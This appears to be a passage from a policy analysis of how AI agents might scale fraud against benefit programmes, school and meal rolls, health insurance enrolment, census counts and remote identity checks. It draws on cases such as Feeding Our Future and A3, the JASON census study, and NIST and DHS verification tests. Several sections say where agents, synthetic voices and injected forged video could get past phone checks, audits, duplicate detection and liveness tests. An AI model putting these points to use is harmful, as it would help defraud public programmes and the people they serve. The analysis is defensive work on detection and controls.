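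For unemployment benefits, agents would save an operator more time on weekly certifications than on applications. An operator with 500 false claimants would have to submit 8,000 certifications over 16 weeks. At five minutes each, these would take about 670 hours, compared with 250 for the applications. A script could handle a simple weekly form, but an agent could also reply when the state asks why a claimant turned down a job. Wage records would still make regular benefits much harder to steal than the emergency benefits were. If Congress again let applicants report their earnings without proof, agents would let more operators file large numbers of claims before states had time to investigate.

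Agents would have made little difference to GAO's test of the health insurance marketplace, because applicants could usually ignore requests for documents without losing coverage. Agents would matter more if CMS enforced its deadlines, since an agent could answer every letter on time and attach a plausible document.

Phone checks are also vulnerable. GAO reports that the marketplace's call centre confirms a customer's identity with details such as name, address and date of birth, and that people have already posed as customers on these calls. An agent with a synthetic voice could give the same details, and it wouldn't need to imitate a particular person's voice because these checks don't compare voices.

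GAO recommends stronger controls, such as a one-time passcode that the customer must provide before a broker can act. California, Georgia and New Mexico already use passcodes in their own marketplaces, though California also accepts a three-way call. The federal government is preparing a similar requirement. A passcode makes it harder to misuse a real person's account, but it does much less against an invented person, because the phone number can belong to the operator.

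Agents could also get past checks that treat silence as a sign of fraud. *Trump admin cancels Obamacare coverage for 760,000, citing improper signups* (Scripps News, 2026) reports that CMS cancelled 315,000 enrolments it called unauthorised, which covered more than 760,000 people. *After Booting 760K People From ACA Plans, Trump Administration Has Added Some* (Appleby, 2026) reports that CMS has since reinstated a small number of people whose coverage it should not have cancelled. Some policy experts ask how many others lost their insurance because they didn't open a letter or answer a call. Insurers had until mid-to-late November to report how many people behind another 419,000 sign-ups had not responded. Such checks could miss an invented enrollee whose agent replies promptly and cancel the insurance of a real person who ignores calls from unknown numbers.

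## Schools, clinics and contractors that pad their own rolls

Schools, clinics and insurers that are paid per head receive the money themselves, unlike an outsider who invents an insurance customer. They often also supply the evidence that the people they are paid for exist. A school reports its own attendance, for example, and a meal site counts its own meals, so checks on applicants do little to prevent padding.

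A false name costs a provider almost nothing and nearly always brings in money, so punishment is the only real deterrent. Suppose each false name brings in $1,000, and a provider that gets caught has to repay everything and loses a further $1 million. If the chance of getting caught is 10%, padding is profitable on average once there are more than about 111 false names, and each further name adds $900. Large-scale padding loses money on average only if it makes getting caught more likely. With 500 false names and a 40% chance of getting caught, the provider would lose $100,000 on average.

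Somebody else is supposed to watch the provider, but in some of the largest cases the watcher was also earning money from the enrolments.

### A3's online charter schools

Charter schools are publicly funded but independently run. In California, a school district can authorise one and collect a fee for overseeing it. Sean McManus and Jason Schrock ran A3 Education, which controlled 19 online charter schools. According to the San Diego County District Attorney's Office, they sought out small districts with little oversight experience and offered them the fees as extra income. A district that shut down an A3 school would have lost that income.

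California paid A3's charter schools according to the number of students. KSL's *Charter schools accused of stealing $50M from California* reports that A3 allegedly paid sports leagues as little as $25 per child for the details it needed to enrol the children, who didn't know how A3 was using their names. Voice of San Diego, a local news site, reports that the most lucrative part of the scheme was enrolling thousands of students who never took a class.

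California's basic grant at the time was roughly $7,500 to $9,000 per pupil a year, depending on the grade. Even a tenth of a year's funding would have been 30 times the $25. Identity proofing would not have helped, because these were real children with genuine details. A search for duplicates could have caught only those enrolled at another school at the same time.

Reports of the case give several totals that measure different things. Prosecutors accused the pair of fraudulently obtaining at least $400 million in state funds from 2016 to 2019 (Los Angeles Times, *A3 charter school ringleaders plead guilty to massive fraud scheme*, 2021). That is roughly everything the schools received. Voice of San Diego reports that about $80 million went to companies the two men controlled. The San Diego County District Attorney's Office puts the money siphoned off at more than $50 million and says the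 pleas led to the return of over $210 million in assets (*Guilty Pleas in A3 Charter School Case*, 2021). Recovering that much is unusual, and the judge largely credited the defendants' cooperation (Los Angeles Times, *A3 charter school fraud ringleader sentenced to 4 years in prison*, 2021).

Schools can also report students who don't exist. According to the Arizona Attorney General's Office (*Former Principal of Closed Goodyear Charter School Sentenced to 3.75 Years*), the principal, chief executive and vice principal of a charter school in Goodyear reported hundreds of fake students. The school received money for them from the state education department and two federal departments, and the court ordered the principal to repay $2.5 million.

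### Feeding Our Future

The largest of these frauds to reach a verdict involved free meals for children in Minnesota. The federal government pays for each meal. "Sites" such as childcare centres serve the food and count the meals. A "sponsor" checks the sites' claims and sends them to the state education department, which pays the sponsor. The sponsor keeps 10–15% and passes the rest to the sites, according to the IRS's *U.S. Attorney announces federal charges against 47 defendants* (2022). A sponsor therefore loses income when it rejects a false claim.

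In April 2021, sites sponsored by the nonprofit Feeding Our Future claimed 11.8 million meals and snacks, and the state paid nearly $32 million for them, according to the Minnesota Office of the Legislative Auditor's *Minnesota Department of Education* (2024). At that average of about $2.70 each, claiming two a day for an invented child would have brought in about $160 a month. The organisation handled $3.4 million in 2019 and nearly $200 million in 2021. In total, the scheme fraudulently obtained more than $240 million, and the organisation kept over $18 million in fees, according to the IRS's *Feeding Our Future ringleader sentenced to 500 months* (2026).

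The forgeries were crude. The 2022 charges describe one list of children made with a website that generates random names, and others in which a spreadsheet formula picked ages between 7 and 17. KSTP's *IRS agent testifies about fake, ‘frankly absurd’ names on attendance rosters* reports that some children were listed with a different age a month later, perhaps because the formula had picked a new number.

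An IRS agent compared the lists with school enrolment records. Sahan Journal, a Minnesota news site, reported the results from a trial in 2024:

- One list had more than 3,000 names, of which 177 matched any of the 193,000 pupils in the districts with meal sites.
- A mosque's lists for January and February 2021 contained the same 1,082 names in the same order.
- Nearly three-quarters of the names submitted for the mosque also appeared at a site ten miles away.
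- The children included "Serious Problem" and "Friday Donations".

Defence lawyers argued that anyone could collect food from most of the sites and that staff didn't have to check identity. This might explain why some names were missing from the school records, but not why a thousand children would appear in the same order for two months.

The state looked at some of this paperwork while the fraud was going on. In March 2021, the education department stopped paying Feeding Our Future and asked for records from 104 sites. The Legislative Auditor later re-examined the files of 28 of them. Thirteen had claimed exactly the same number of meals every day they were open that month, and the daily claims of another eight varied by no more than ten meals. Twenty-five had not supplied menus. The department still paid all 28 in full, a total of $10.1 million for one month. The Legislative Auditor chose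 these sites because the indictments named them or their suppliers, so the other 76 may have had better records.

The department had some reasons for paying. Feeding Our Future had sued it, and in April 2021 a judge called the halt in payments "a real problem". Pandemic rules let parents collect several days of meals at once, so perfect attendance was no longer clear evidence of fraud. The department also couldn't subpoena bank records. It told the Legislative Auditor that its oversight had met the applicable standards.

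But the department could have visited the sites, and it produced no record of doing so during the pandemic. It received at least 30 complaints about Feeding Our Future or its sites between June 2018 and December 2021. It usually began by passing the complaint to Feeding Our Future, and it often relied on the director's answers. It also accepted an audit by an accountant Feeding Our Future had hired. Minnesota's accountancy board later found that the audit fell short of professional standards and had helped the fraud continue.

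The FBI told the department in February 2021 that it had received allegations that Feeding Our Future was not providing the meals it claimed. Agents searched the organisation's offices in January 2022. In May 2026, a judge sentenced its director, Aimee Bock, to 500 months in prison and ordered her to repay nearly $243 million, according to CBS News' *Feeding Our Future fraud ringleader Aimee Bock sentenced to 41+ years*. Sixty-five people had been convicted by the time the U.S. Department of Justice published *Two More Defendants Plead Guilty in Feeding Our Future Fraud Scheme*.

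### Insurance brokers

Health insurance brokers can profit by enrolling real people without their consent. At the commission mentioned earlier of $5 to $30 per person per month, a broker who signed up 1,000 people this way would earn $60,000 to $360,000 a year.

GAO reports that the federal marketplace received about 275,000 complaints between January and August 2024. In about 183,000, people said somebody had enrolled them without their consent, and in the other 90,000 or so, they said somebody had changed their plan. Victims can lose access to their doctor or face an unexpected tax bill, and some learn about the policy only when the IRS writes to them.

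Complaints miss people who never notice and may include some who forgot what they had agreed to. GAO therefore also looked for applications on which at least three different brokers had submitted changes for the same start date. It found at least 160,000 in 2024, or 1.5% of the applications it examined, up from 30,000 (0.4%) in 2023. This method misses cases in which a single broker enrolled someone without permission or two brokers kept taking a customer from each other.

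Brokers could do this because the marketplace took their word that customers had consented. According to GAO, about 96,000 registered brokers could open any customer's record by entering a name and date of birth and stating that they had consent. The marketplace doesn't routinely review the proof of consent, which people in the industry told GAO is easy to forge. Some accounts ran 600 to 1,000 searches in a day or submitted more than 800 enrolments. Officials suspected that several people were sharing a login, though software could produce the same pattern.

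Insurers have little financial reason to object when a broker enrolls people without their knowledge. Those customers won't make claims on policies they don't know about, so the insurer keeps the whole subsidy, less the broker's commission.

In July 2024, the marketplace began blocking changes by brokers who weren't already attached to the customer's policy, unless the customer joined a call to approve the change. Officials said plan changes involving brokers then fell by nearly 70%. Yet officials confirmed more than four times as many complaints in 2025 as in 2023. Some of those probably concern earlier enrolments, because victims can take months to find out. The block also didn't cover most new applications, so dishonest brokers could still submit those. The marketplace suspended 850 brokers in 2024 but reinstated all of them by May 2025, saying it needed to follow its own procedures more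 closely.

### Lists that go out of date

A roll can also be too long without anyone lying. Patients who emigrate seldom tell their doctor, and a doctor paid per patient has no financial reason to ask. In mid-2024, family doctors in England had more than 63 million registered patients, while the Office for National Statistics estimated the population at about 58.6 million. The gap of nearly five million is about 8% of the population.

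At £130.07 each, five million patients would cost about £650 million a year, but that is probably well above the true waste. The population estimate may miss some real residents, and some patients live just across the border in Wales or Scotland. The government may also decide roughly how much to spend on family doctors before it sets the price per patient. In that case, ghost patients mostly move money from practices with accurate lists to those with inaccurate ones, as in the fixed pool described earlier.

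The usual way to find ghost patients is to write to people and remove those who don't reply. As with the cancelled insurance policies, some of those removed will be real people, who may discover the mistake only when they fall ill.

Something similar happens in Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for Americans on low incomes. Each state runs its own version, and most pay private insurers a monthly fee per member. If a member moves from Ohio to Indiana and signs up there, Ohio may keep paying until it learns about the move. The US health department's inspector general found that Medicaid paid about $117 million in August 2020 for some 327,000 people who were enrolled in two states, or about $360 each. In July 2025, CMS, the federal agency that oversees Medicaid, said that an average of 1.2 million people were enrolled in two or more states each month in 2024. At $360 a month each,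 the unnecessary payments would total about $5 billion a year, although not all of these people were in plans that charge a monthly fee.

These people exist and most have done nothing wrong, so neither count measures fraud. An insurer or practice that knows a member has left and doesn't report it is harder to classify. It is paid as much as one that invents a member, with much less risk of prosecution.

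### What AI agents would add

There is no sign that AI agents were involved in the school and meal frauds. Prosecutors charged A3's leaders in 2019, and the searches at Feeding Our Future took place ten months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. GAO attributes the broker problem to weak checks on consent and access. Any claim about what agents would add to these schemes is therefore inferred from what they can do in other settings.

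AI agents could produce more convincing false records. An agent could give each false pupil a plausible name, occasional absences, essays that improve over the year and emails from a worried parent. It could also fake a recorded phone call in which a customer agrees to a new insurance plan. But better forgeries would not have earned Feeding Our Future much more while the scheme lasted, because the state was already paying claims backed by bad ones. They would mainly have made the fraud harder to prove afterwards.

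| Warning sign | Could an agent remove it? |
|---|---|
| The same names in the same order every week | Yes |
| Identical meal counts every day | Yes, though a spreadsheet could too |
| Names missing from school records | Only if the provider has a list of real pupils |
| More children than the town could contain | No, unless the provider claims for fewer |
| Little food bought | It can write invoices, but can't make the bank records match |
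| An empty building | No |

Agents matter more where an auditor relies on records of activity. In 2016, Ohio checked login records and other evidence of how long students had spent learning at the Electronic Classroom of Tomorrow, a large online charter school. The state could confirm only about 6,300 of the 15,300 full-time students it had paid for, and it demanded about $60 million back. Today an agent could log in for each of the 9,000 unconfirmed students. At the $5 a term assumed earlier for an agent's coursework, this would cost about $90,000 a year.

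Better forgeries also weaken spot checks. Suppose a tenth of the names on a roll are false and an auditor reads 30 files chosen at random. If the auditor recognises four out of five false files, the chance of finding at least one is 92%. If agents write the files and the auditor recognises only one in twenty, the chance falls to 14%.

Much of the best evidence in these cases didn't depend on whether a document looked genuine, which is the main reply to this worry. One Minnesota site claimed to serve 6,000 meals a day to children, more than double its town's population, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. Another claimed to feed 2,000 children a week, about half the school-age children in town, as Sahan Journal reported when prosecutors announced the charges. Bank records can show that a site bought little food, and a visit can show that nobody is eating there. Insiders can report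 a scheme however good its paperwork is, as one did at the survey company Op4G.

This reply is largely right, but such evidence can take a long time to stop a fraud. Minnesota had complaints and impossible-looking claims well before the payments ended, and most of the money went out in 2021. Checking for implausible totals also catches only providers that pad heavily. A school with 1,000 real pupils and 50 false ones would not stand out, and if it bought real children's details, as A3 allegedly did, the names would also match official records.

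An auditor could still phone the parents of those 50 children, but if the numbers came from the school's own files, an AI agent with a synthetic voice might answer. GAO found marketplace applications with contact details that seemed to belong to the broker, so auditors need to get phone numbers and addresses from a source other than the provider.

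## Census counts, seats and population-based funding

Anyone who wants to add invented people to a census usually has to place them at an address the government already knows about, whereas a school can add names to its own register. The US Census Bureau keeps a Master Address File, which it built from postal delivery routes and other records and checks in the field where necessary. This list makes it harder to add invented people to a census than to a programme that takes applications from anyone, even though the census doesn't require residents to prove who they are.

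### How a form becomes part of the count

The code mailed to a household links its online response to an entry on the bureau's address list. If a household responds without a code, software tries to match the typed address to the list, and clerks handle those it can't match. If two forms give the same address, software picks between them, with help from clerks and sometimes a visit.

Field workers called enumerators then visit the addresses that haven't responded. If a home looks occupied but nobody ever answers the door, the bureau estimates how many people live there from similar homes nearby. This method, called imputation, accounted for about 0.4% of the US population count in 2000.

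Suppose an operator submits 1,000 false forms without codes, each claiming that five people live at a randomly chosen occupied address. About 74% of occupied homes sent in their own form in 2020, according to the National Academies. At that rate, 740 of the false forms would conflict with a real one. The other 260 might be accepted, because those households would appear to have responded and an enumerator may never visit. But each accepted form replaces a real household. If the average household has 2.5 people, the 260 forms would add 2.5 people each, or 650 in total, and the bureau would have 740 duplicates to investigate.

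A thousand false applications for student aid don't conflict with anything in this way, unless a victim whose identity was stolen applies too. A false census form also differs in that it benefits a state or city, so the people with a motive are mostly politicians, officials and activists.

### The JASON study

Before the first US census to rely mainly on the internet, the bureau asked JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, how to check online forms that arrive without a code. JASON's *Respondent Validation for Non-ID Processing in the 2020 Decennial Census* (2015) describes six overlapping threats:

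- Hackers break into the system for fun or bragging rights.
- Social media campaigns persuade people not to respond.
- Fake census websites or apps steal personal details, or convince people that they have already been counted.
- A city or district adds people to homes, including vacant ones.
- A national campaign tries to shift seats in the House of Representatives.
- Individuals send in joke names or list their pets.

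JASON thought hackers might be the most dangerous. It expected false forms without codes to play "at most, only a small role", and thought a well-prepared bureau could easily detect any large attempt to use them.

The main reason is that most false forms would list an address that also appears on somebody else's form. Suppose 2% of forms without codes are false. By the end of the count, 90% of the false forms have clashed with another form, compared with 3% of the honest ones, perhaps because two people in the same home both responded. Out of 1,000 forms without codes, about 951 honest and 2 false ones have no clash. The false share among these forms is about 0.2%, down from 2%, and nobody has had to show an ID.

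To avoid duplicating real responses, an operator would need to know which homes were empty but listed as occupied, or which households still had not responded late in the count. JASON therefore advised the bureau to watch for clusters of duplicates in one area, bursts of duplicates near the deadline, and forms for homes listed as unoccupied. The bureau could also check whether many responses for one city came from internet connections elsewhere.

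JASON was more worried that checks would stop real people from being counted. It compared the census with a bank, where strict checks make sense because a thief who gets into an account may take a lot of money, while a customer who is wrongly blocked will usually phone up and try again. A person filling in a census form gains almost nothing personally and may give up at the first awkward question. In the example above, 980 of the 1,000 forms are honest and 20 are false. An identity check that stopped 18 of the false ones but made 5% of honest people give up would leave 49 real households uncounted.

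The households lost would probably also be unrepresentative of the population. People without a code are often those the post doesn't reach reliably, and commercial identity services work worst for people with few financial records. JASON therefore recommended against relying on such services. It advised the bureau to accept any form that matched a valid address nobody else had claimed. It also suggested a legal standard for rejecting a form only if it was more likely than not to be invalid.

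Something like the problem JASON feared did happen in 2020, though on an unknown scale. In March, the U.S. Census Bureau acknowledged in its *Statement on 2020 Census Internet Response Security Precautions* (2020) that some online sessions were ending unexpectedly. The bureau was using commercial AI services to screen responses, and it told people it had blocked to try a different browser or device. They could also respond by phone or on paper. Being blocked would probably have deterred some busy parents but not a determined fraudster.

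### Which of JASON's assumptions agents weaken

JASON dismissed individual mischief because it had always been too small to matter. That was reasonable when a prankster had to type each form, but one person with an AI agent could now submit thousands of plausible ones. A script could have done much the same in 2015, and JASON did expect automated fraud, but it expected many automated forms to be detectable because they would come from the same browser and connection in quick succession. In its tests, the technical details of two browsers chosen at random had only about a one in a million chance of matching. Agents can vary the forms more, with believable families and different timing, but they still need internet connections that don't look suspicious together.

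Agents could also answer a clerk who phones or emails about a duplicate. If both households insist that they live at the address, the clerk may have to send someone to look.

Some of the report's more inventive ideas now look weaker. JASON suggested that people could upload a photo of their front door, so that an enumerator could find the door even if nobody was home. An image generator can produce such a photo, so it helps only if someone goes to look for the door. JASON also suggested letting people vouch for others once the bureau had accepted their own forms. Douceur's proof about vouching implies that a few false members of such a network could vouch for many more.

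Another idea was to invite people to enter the last two digits of their Social Security number. Someone guessing would be wrong 99% of the time, but an operator with stolen identities would often have the right digits.

The codes mailed to households offer much better protection. JASON proposed choosing a billion valid codes at random from ten trillion possible ones, so each guess would have a 1 in 10,000 chance of working. Guessing 1,000 valid codes would take about ten million attempts, which the bureau would almost certainly notice. Agents also can't add new homes to the address list or answer the door when an enumerator visits.

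Agents may be most useful to someone who wants to disrupt a census count rather than inflate it. JASON warned that a region flooded with false forms might have to tighten its standards or cut back on follow-up visits, and would then miss real residents. An operator could therefore harm a rival region even if the bureau caught every false form. Agents would help this attack directly by making forms cheaper to produce, and the duplicates that would expose an attempt to inflate a count would serve the attacker's purpose here. JASON's conclusion that false forms can't easily inflate the count still seems right, but it is less reassuring about this kind of disruption.

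### What happened in 2020

Far more households responded without a code in 2020 than in 2010. In 2010, people could pick up a form without a code at a library or other public place, and these forms added the residents of 676,000 homes to the count. In 2020, the bureau received forms without codes for 17.6 million households, and such forms made up 9.4% of all household enumerations.

The 3.6% that the bureau discarded represent about 630,000 households, and it is not known how many were genuine. The forms it kept were of lower quality than those with codes. The National Academies cite a follow-up survey which found that people listed on forms without codes were less likely to have been counted correctly. The bureau also had to impute all of a person's details more often for these forms. They were still better than information from neighbours, which the bureau often uses when a household doesn't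 respond.

The extra errors weren't necessarily fraud. Someone who has just moved is more likely both to have lost the letter with the code and to give the wrong address. The discarded forms also wouldn't include false families at real addresses, whether the bureau counted them or chose a genuine form instead when it resolved duplicates.

The bureau could measure this more directly by visiting a random sample of the addresses behind unchallenged forms without codes. If it visited 2,000 and found no invented households, it could be fairly confident that the true share was below about 0.15%. It would have to visit soon after the forms arrived, before too many real families had moved away.

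### How few people can move a seat

Each state starts with one of the 435 House seats. The other 385 go one at a time to whichever state has the highest priority value,

P/√(n(n − 1))

where P is the state's population and n is the number of seats it would have after getting the next one. The value is an average (the geometric mean) of the number of people per seat before and after the state gets that seat.

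The official apportionment populations for 2020 were 20,215,751 for New York and 5,709,752 for Minnesota. New York was competing for its 27th seat and Minnesota for its eighth, and Minnesota won the last seat in the House by about 3 points out of 763,000. The same calculation for 2000 has Utah competing with North Carolina:

| Census | State that missed the last seat | Its priority value | State that won it | Its priority value | Extra people the loser needed |
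|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | New York (27th seat) | 762,994 | Minnesota (8th seat) | 762,998 | 89 |
| 2000 | Utah (4th seat) | 645,684 | North Carolina (13th seat) | 645,931 | 856 |

New York would also have kept its seat if the bureau had counted 26 fewer people in Minnesota. JASON put Utah's shortfall in 2000 at 80 people, and a summary from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) repeated that figure as evidence that the threshold for manipulating a census is "surprisingly low". The official populations imply a shortfall of 856, which is more than ten times as large but still very few people in a state of 2.2 million.

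Ordinary counting decisions can easily change a state's count by more than margins like these. In 2000, imputation added roughly 4,500 people to Utah's population, or about 0.2%, half the national rate. Utah sued, arguing that imputation was a kind of statistical sampling, which the law does not allow for apportioning seats. The Supreme Court disagreed, and North Carolina kept the seat.

A small margin is also hard for a fraudster to exploit, because nobody knows which state will have one until the count is over. There was one House seat for about every 761,000 people in 2020, so an operator who adds f false residents to a state without knowing how close it is to another seat has a roughly f/761,000 chance of gaining one. Adding 10,000 people gives a chance of about 1.3%. At the earlier example's rate of 650 people added per 1,000 false forms, this would take about 15,400 forms and produce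 11,400 duplicates. An even chance of gaining a seat would require about 380,000 false residents, 585,000 forms and 433,000 duplicates.

Funding doesn't have these thresholds, so a city can gain a little from every false resident. But it has less need to invent residents, because it can legally spend money on encouraging real ones to respond.

### Censuses inflated from inside

The safeguards against duplicates rely on the people running the count wanting it to be accurate. In some of the best-known inflated censuses, local officials and communities had reasons to want a higher number, as did the schools and meal sites that padded their own rolls.

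Kenya's 2009 census counted 1,025,756 people in Mandera, a poor area on the border with Somalia, up from 250,372 ten years earlier. This implies growth of about 15% a year, while births and deaths alone rarely produce more than 4%. In August 2010, the planning minister, Wycliffe Oparanya, cancelled the results for eight northern districts, including those in Mandera. He said that births and deaths could not explain the growth and that the age and sex profiles were abnormal. Population affected parliamentary boundaries and development money, so communities had a clear reason to exaggerate their numbers. Some of the increase may have been real migration from Somalia, but the 2019 census found only 867,457 people in Mandera, which suggests that the 2009 figure was much too high.

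In Nigeria, regions have competed over census results since independence because population affects seats and shares of national revenue. The government threw out the disputed results of a 1962 count and held another in 1963, which found 55.7 million people, up from 30.4 million in 1952–53. The 1991 census found about 89 million, which implies growth of only 1.7% a year since 1963, an implausibly low rate for a country with such large families. If the 1991 count was accurate and growth had been 2.5% a year, Nigeria would have had about 45 million people in 1963, 11 million fewer than the official total. This estimate is rough because the 1991 census could have missed people.

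These cases involved paper forms and human enumerators. An agent could now give invented residents a realistic mix of ages, which would remove one of the signs that Kenya's minister relied on. But it could do little to hide that a population had quadrupled in a decade, or that a later census didn't find the same people.

### India's census and reasons to hide

India is holding its first digital census, originally planned for 2021. In the first phase, between April and September 2026, most of the country listed its homes and their contents. The second phase, which counts people, runs into March 2027 in most places.

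Residents can fill in the form online before an enumerator arrives. News On Air (2026), India's public radio news service, reports that 14.4 million households had done so in the first phase by May 17. Webindia123's *Census 2027* (2026) reports that online response for the second phase opened in Goa, Punjab, Uttar Pradesh and most of Uttarakhand on November 16. Residents log in with a mobile number, answer 40 questions and receive an ID to give to the enumerator, who visits whether or not they have responded online. Visits in these areas began on December 1.

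An invented household is much harder to add to India's census than to the US census, where a form can be counted without anyone seeing the home. An agent could complete India's online form, but someone at the address would still have to give the enumerator the form's ID. The enumerator then confirms the information, according to PIB's *Census 2027* (2026), a guide from the Indian government's press office. Officials also use satellite images to divide the country into blocks without gaps or overlaps. The main weakness is a dishonest enumerator, as in any census that relies on visits.

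India has assigned about 3.1 million enumerators and supervisors to its census, which has a total budget of ₹117 billion, or around 80 rupees (roughly a dollar) per resident. Visiting every home would cost far more per person in a country with high wages, which is a large part of why the US prefers people to respond on their own.

*Census 2027* (Senjo M R, 2026) reports that the second phase of India's census asks for each person's Aadhaar number (the national identity number), voter ID number, mobile number and number of bank accounts. Asking for identity numbers could help officials find people listed in two places. It could also make people afraid to answer, even though the law forbids the census office from sharing personal information with other institutions or using it in court.

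*False information provided in the census to avail Annapurna Yojana* (2026), an article in the Bengali newspaper Sangbad Pratidin, reports that many families are hiding homes and cars on the census because they fear losing welfare benefits, including public health insurance. This is a press report rather than a measurement, so the number of families could be small. Hiding a car doesn't change the headcount, but it could make an area look poorer than it is.

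People who are afraid of the census may also hide themselves, which reduces the count. In June, a census official in Delhi said that enumerators had struggled to count tenants and had won them over with street plays and publicity vans, according to ANI's *Census Needs No Documents, Says Official* (2026). He also had to deny any link between the census and a separate revision of the voter rolls, and assured residents they didn't need to show documents. A stricter identity check might catch a few invented people, but it would probably make this reluctance worse.

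### Online response elsewhere and in 2030

Canada and Australia, which scheduled censuses for May and August 2026 respectively, also use online forms as the main way to respond. The US plans to rely on online response again in 2030. The National Academies recommend that the Census Bureau use its 2020 data to design tests of which response methods work best.

Those tests would be a good opportunity to try out AI agents. JASON recommended that outside teams try to defeat the census's defences in every test before 2020, and that the experts who had built the defences not be on those teams. A team with current agents could submit false forms without codes in a test area, and the bureau could count how many survived the search for duplicates. The bureau could also track real households that its security software blocked and find out how many were never counted.

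## Checking identity remotely

JASON expected a strict identity check to exclude more real households than false ones from the US census. Programmes that pay money have a stronger reason to check identity, and they increasingly do so online. *US Social Security becomes major test of digital identity at scale* (Kimery, 2026) reports that the Social Security Administration has reached 105 million online accounts. Login.gov, which the federal government runs, and ID.me, a private company, are central to this kind of access.

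### The five parts of a remote check

A thorough remote check has five parts, though many programmes use only some of them.

The programme first compares the applicant's name, birth date and Social Security number with official records. *Identity Verification* (Cruz Cain, 2026), GAO testimony to Congress, gives the example of an applicant called John Smith. The programme must determine which of thousands of John Smiths the applicant claims to be. A match shows that a person with those details exists, but not that the applicant is that person.

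Next, the applicant photographs a driver's licence or passport. Software checks for signs of tampering and compares the printed text with the barcode. A pass suggests the document is genuine and the applicant has it. This check is weaker than an in-person inspection, where a clerk can feel the raised letters and put the card under an ultraviolet lamp.

The applicant then takes a selfie or a short video, and software runs two separate checks. Face matching compares the applicant with the photo on the document. Liveness detection looks for signs that a living person is in front of the camera, rather than a mask or a picture on a screen. Together they show that the document's owner was present.

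The programme can also check signals from the applicant's phone and device, such as how long the phone number has existed or whether the same device has sent other applications. These signals don't establish who anyone is, but they are useful against a Sybil attack because one operator's identities often share equipment, though members of a family may also share a phone.

Finally, the programme can send a few cents to the applicant's bank account and ask for the exact amount. The right answer shows that the applicant has access to the account. If the bank also confirms the holder's name, the programme knows whose account it is.

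| Check | Invented identity | Stolen identity | Rented identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Details against records | Usually fails, unless built partly from real details | Passes | Passes |
| Document image | Fails if the software spots the forgery | Passes if the thief has the real document | Passes |
| Live face | Depends on the document check | Usually fails | Passes |
| Phone and device | Fails if many identities share equipment | Fails if many identities share equipment | Usually passes |
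| Bank account | Fails if the bank checks its customers well | Fails unless the thief controls an account in the victim's name | Passes |

### The US standard

Temoshok, Abruzzi and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Identity Guidelines*, set out the US government's technical requirements for these checks. Their document is part of SP 800-63-4, a standard from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It defines three identity assurance levels (IALs):

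| Level | What the applicant must do | What it is meant to stop |
|---|---|---|
| IAL1 | Show one piece of evidence and prove that it is theirs; face matching is optional | Mass automated enrolment, invented identities, use of leaked details |
| IAL2 | Show stronger evidence, usually two pieces, and pass stricter checks of ownership | Basic forgeries, stolen documents, simple deception of victims |
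| IAL3 | Attend a supervised session on site and give a biometric, such as a face image or fingerprint | Advanced forgeries and deception |

The meaning of IAL1 has changed. Under the 2017 version, which GAO's testimony still describes, a service at that level could accept whatever the applicant typed without checking it. A programme that advertises "IAL1" may or may not check identity, depending on which version it follows.

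An applicant can reach IAL2 without automated face matching. NIST's *Identity Assurance Level Requirements* also accept a code mailed to an address that official records confirm, or a signed digital credential. They don't accept as proof of identity answers to personal questions, such as the credit-report questions that HealthCare.gov asked GAO's fictitious applicants.

The standard allows quite high error rates. Software that checks documents may accept up to 10% of fraudulent documents and reject up to 10% of genuine ones. Face matching may wrongly reject one real person in 100 and accept one impostor in 10,000. Fewer than 7% of attempts to impersonate someone with a fake face may succeed.

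If these errors were independent, a service could meet the document and face-matching limits and still turn away about 11% of real applicants (1 − 0.9 × 0.99). A fraudster with both a forged document and a fake face would get past both checks up to 0.7% of the time (10% × 7%). That is slightly above the 0.5% at which a $20 attempt on a $3,700 grant breaks even, so a programme also has to limit how often one operator can try. The errors probably aren't independent, since someone who is good at forging documents may also be good at faking faces.

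The standard warns that every kind of remote check, including a live video call with a trained official, is vulnerable to AI-made images and video. An attacker may insert the forgery between the camera and the software that examines the picture, so the software never receives a real camera's output. Services must therefore look for signs that the picture came from a genuine camera and analyse it for manipulation. Officials on video calls must ask the applicant to make unpredictable movements. Temoshok and colleagues say that liveness detection and live document capture make these attacks harder but are "not sufficient to address all possible cases."

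NIST's *Threats and Security Considerations* lists forged documents, invented identities and automated applications as threats, and recommends controls for each, whether or not the attacker uses AI. NIST is sensible not to treat AI as a separate kind of threat, because a programme usually can't tell how somebody made a forgery.

### How well the checks work

The best evidence on wrongful rejection comes from a test by the General Services Administration (GSA), the agency that runs Login.gov. *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification* (Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues, 2024) reports the test, which covered five commercial products and 3,991 people. Participants used their own phones to photograph their ID and take a selfie, repeating this for each product in random order. All of them were who they claimed to be, so every rejection was a mistake.

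Of the five products, four rejected 10.5%, 14.3%, 14.6% and 15.8% of people, and the fifth rejected 53.1%. One product rejected Black participants and those with darker skin significantly more often than its average, and another rejected Asian American and Pacific Islander participants less often.

The other results don't prove that those products treated everyone equally. The one that rejected 14.3% overall could have rejected anywhere from 6.4% to 22.2% of a group without being counted as unfair. The NIST standard is stricter about the biometric part of the check, where no demographic group may do more than 25% worse than the population as a whole.

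Real programmes could do better or worse than these figures. Participants never learned whether they had passed, so nobody could retake a blurred photo after a rejection. If a second attempt were independent of the first, the best product's rejection rate would fall from 10.5% to about 1%, but someone whose old phone takes bad pictures is likely to fail again. The study also left out people who gave up partway, and everyone in it had an ID and a phone with a camera. It didn't measure how many fraudsters each product would have stopped.

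The Department of Homeland Security measured both kinds of error in its 2025 Remote Identity Validation Rally. It tested face matching, document checks and liveness detection separately, and set a minimum threshold and a stricter goal for each measure.

Face matching did best. The test used 16 systems, three smartphone models and 1,632 volunteers, according to Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones*. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field* reports that ten systems met every threshold, but three rejected more than half of genuine matches. On the median system, impostors were 11 times more likely to pass as somebody from a similar demographic group. A system that normally accepts one impostor in 10,000 would accept about one in 900 of these impostors, which matters if a thief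 can pick a similar person from many stolen identities.

Document checks did worst. Of seven systems, five accepted too many fraudulent documents and four rejected too many genuine ones, according to Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective*. Only one met the thresholds for both. The fraudulent documents came through a Homeland Security investigations laboratory.

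Liveness results varied widely. Active systems ask the person to do something, such as turn their head, while passive ones only analyse the picture. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* reports that eight of the 12 passive systems had an acceptably low rate of rejecting real people, but only one stopped enough attacks.

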